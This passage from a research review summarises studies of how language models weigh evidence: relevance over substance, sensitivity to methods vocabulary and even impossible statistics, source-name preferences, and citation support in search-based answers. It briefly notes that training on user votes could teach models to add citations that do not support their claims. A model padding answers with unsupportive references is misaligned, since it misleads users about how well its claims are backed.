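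The researchers then had a language model edit the "yes" passages and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage. Adding scientific references, adding information or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone helped no more than the control, and sometimes lowered the win rate. Edits that made the passage more relevant to the question, such as stuffing it with keywords or starting it with a sentence saying that the text was about the question, helped substantially.

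Writers of SEO pages do much the same, so this result suggests that their pages would persuade such models more than their evidence deserves. The result is less informative about whether the models could recognise evidence, because a language model had added the references to existing passages, and a reader could sensibly give such references no weight.

Newer models do respond to signs of evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source presented its number in different ways, from a bare claim to a description of a suitable method with statistics. The researchers measured its influence as

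$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat y - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's estimate, $a$ the source's number and $c$ the average of the others. The score is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the source. In one case the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and an analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52–55%, a score between 0.82 and 0.91.

When one source disagreed with all the others, it had almost no influence on the models' estimates if it made a bare claim, but moved them most of the way towards its own figure if it gave a plausible method. When asked which source was most credible, the models chose the one with the bare claim in 7–36% of cases and the one with a valid method and statistics in 78–100%. This partly overturns the earlier finding. But the tasks differ, so the change may come both from newer models and from using numerical estimates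 instead of edited web pages.

The models responded more to the appearance of evidence than to its quality. Some versions of the message contained impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. With a sample of that size, the interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06. Impossible statistics still increased the message's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. All six models usually identified this error when they reviewed the claim alone. In the conversation they seldom questioned it, and when they did, they often followed the source anyway, as Sonnet did with the analyst's equally narrow interval. Instructions to check the statistics made the models rely less on both valid and impossible numbers.

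Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from training text. In published writing, the vocabulary of research methods usually accompanies good sources, and reported statistics are nearly always consistent, so training on it does little to teach a model to check them. If so, the fault comes partly from text that does give evidence. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the models learned the habit from text. They also found that post-training on tasks with checkable answers strengthened the models' response to methods vocabulary but did not teach them to check numbers.

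All 13 open models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred a claim attributed to a named source over a conflicting one marked "No source available", even though every source was fictional. They generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals. These preferences count against the idea that unsupported text has made models indifferent to sources, but a source's name is very weak evidence for a claim.

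Recognising a reliable source and relying on it are also separate abilities. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), two sources disagree and one has a better record of past accuracy. The researchers swapped the two records and measured, in percentage points, how much the model's choices changed to match. They also measured the effect of reports coming from independent observations rather than the same one.

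| Model | Recognises the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The independence of sources matters when many web pages have copied a claim from each other. A model that ignores it, as GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B nearly did here, could treat ten copies of one listicle as ten confirmations. The test did not vary the models' training, but the differences between models are large enough that the web text they share in training is unlikely to determine how they weigh sources. The weighting is also easy to change. In two Qwen models, an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of past accuracy by 39 and 47 points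 beyond the effect of a structured list of the same evidence.

### Citations in search-based answers

An assistant with a search tool can copy a reference from a page instead of reconstructing it from memory, which should remove much of the fabrication. However, the page may not say what the answer claims. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that on ALCE, an early benchmark for citation support, even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers. This historical baseline is a poor guide to how current assistants perform.

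Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. They collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with search-based models and about 12,000 votes on which answer was better. Post-training on votes like these could teach models to add references for show, but the study did not train a model to test this.

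Good citation support doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Suppose an assistant writes that evening walks lower blood sugar and cites "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner". The page makes the same claim, so the citation passes the test, although neither the answer nor the page gives any evidence. The same is true if the assistant cites the newspaper after reading only the two lines outside the paywall. An auditor would have to trace the claim back to the trial to check whether the evidence supports it.

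A researcher could use the formats that Wettig and colleagues defined to count how many of an assistant's citations lead to listicles or product pages. A high count would not show that the model had learned to prefer such pages in pretraining, because the search engine may return little else. The results of Wan and colleagues suggest that the assistant can then choose a page because it closely matches the question. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a researcher would have to give the same search results to models that differ only in their pretraining text and compare which pages they cite.
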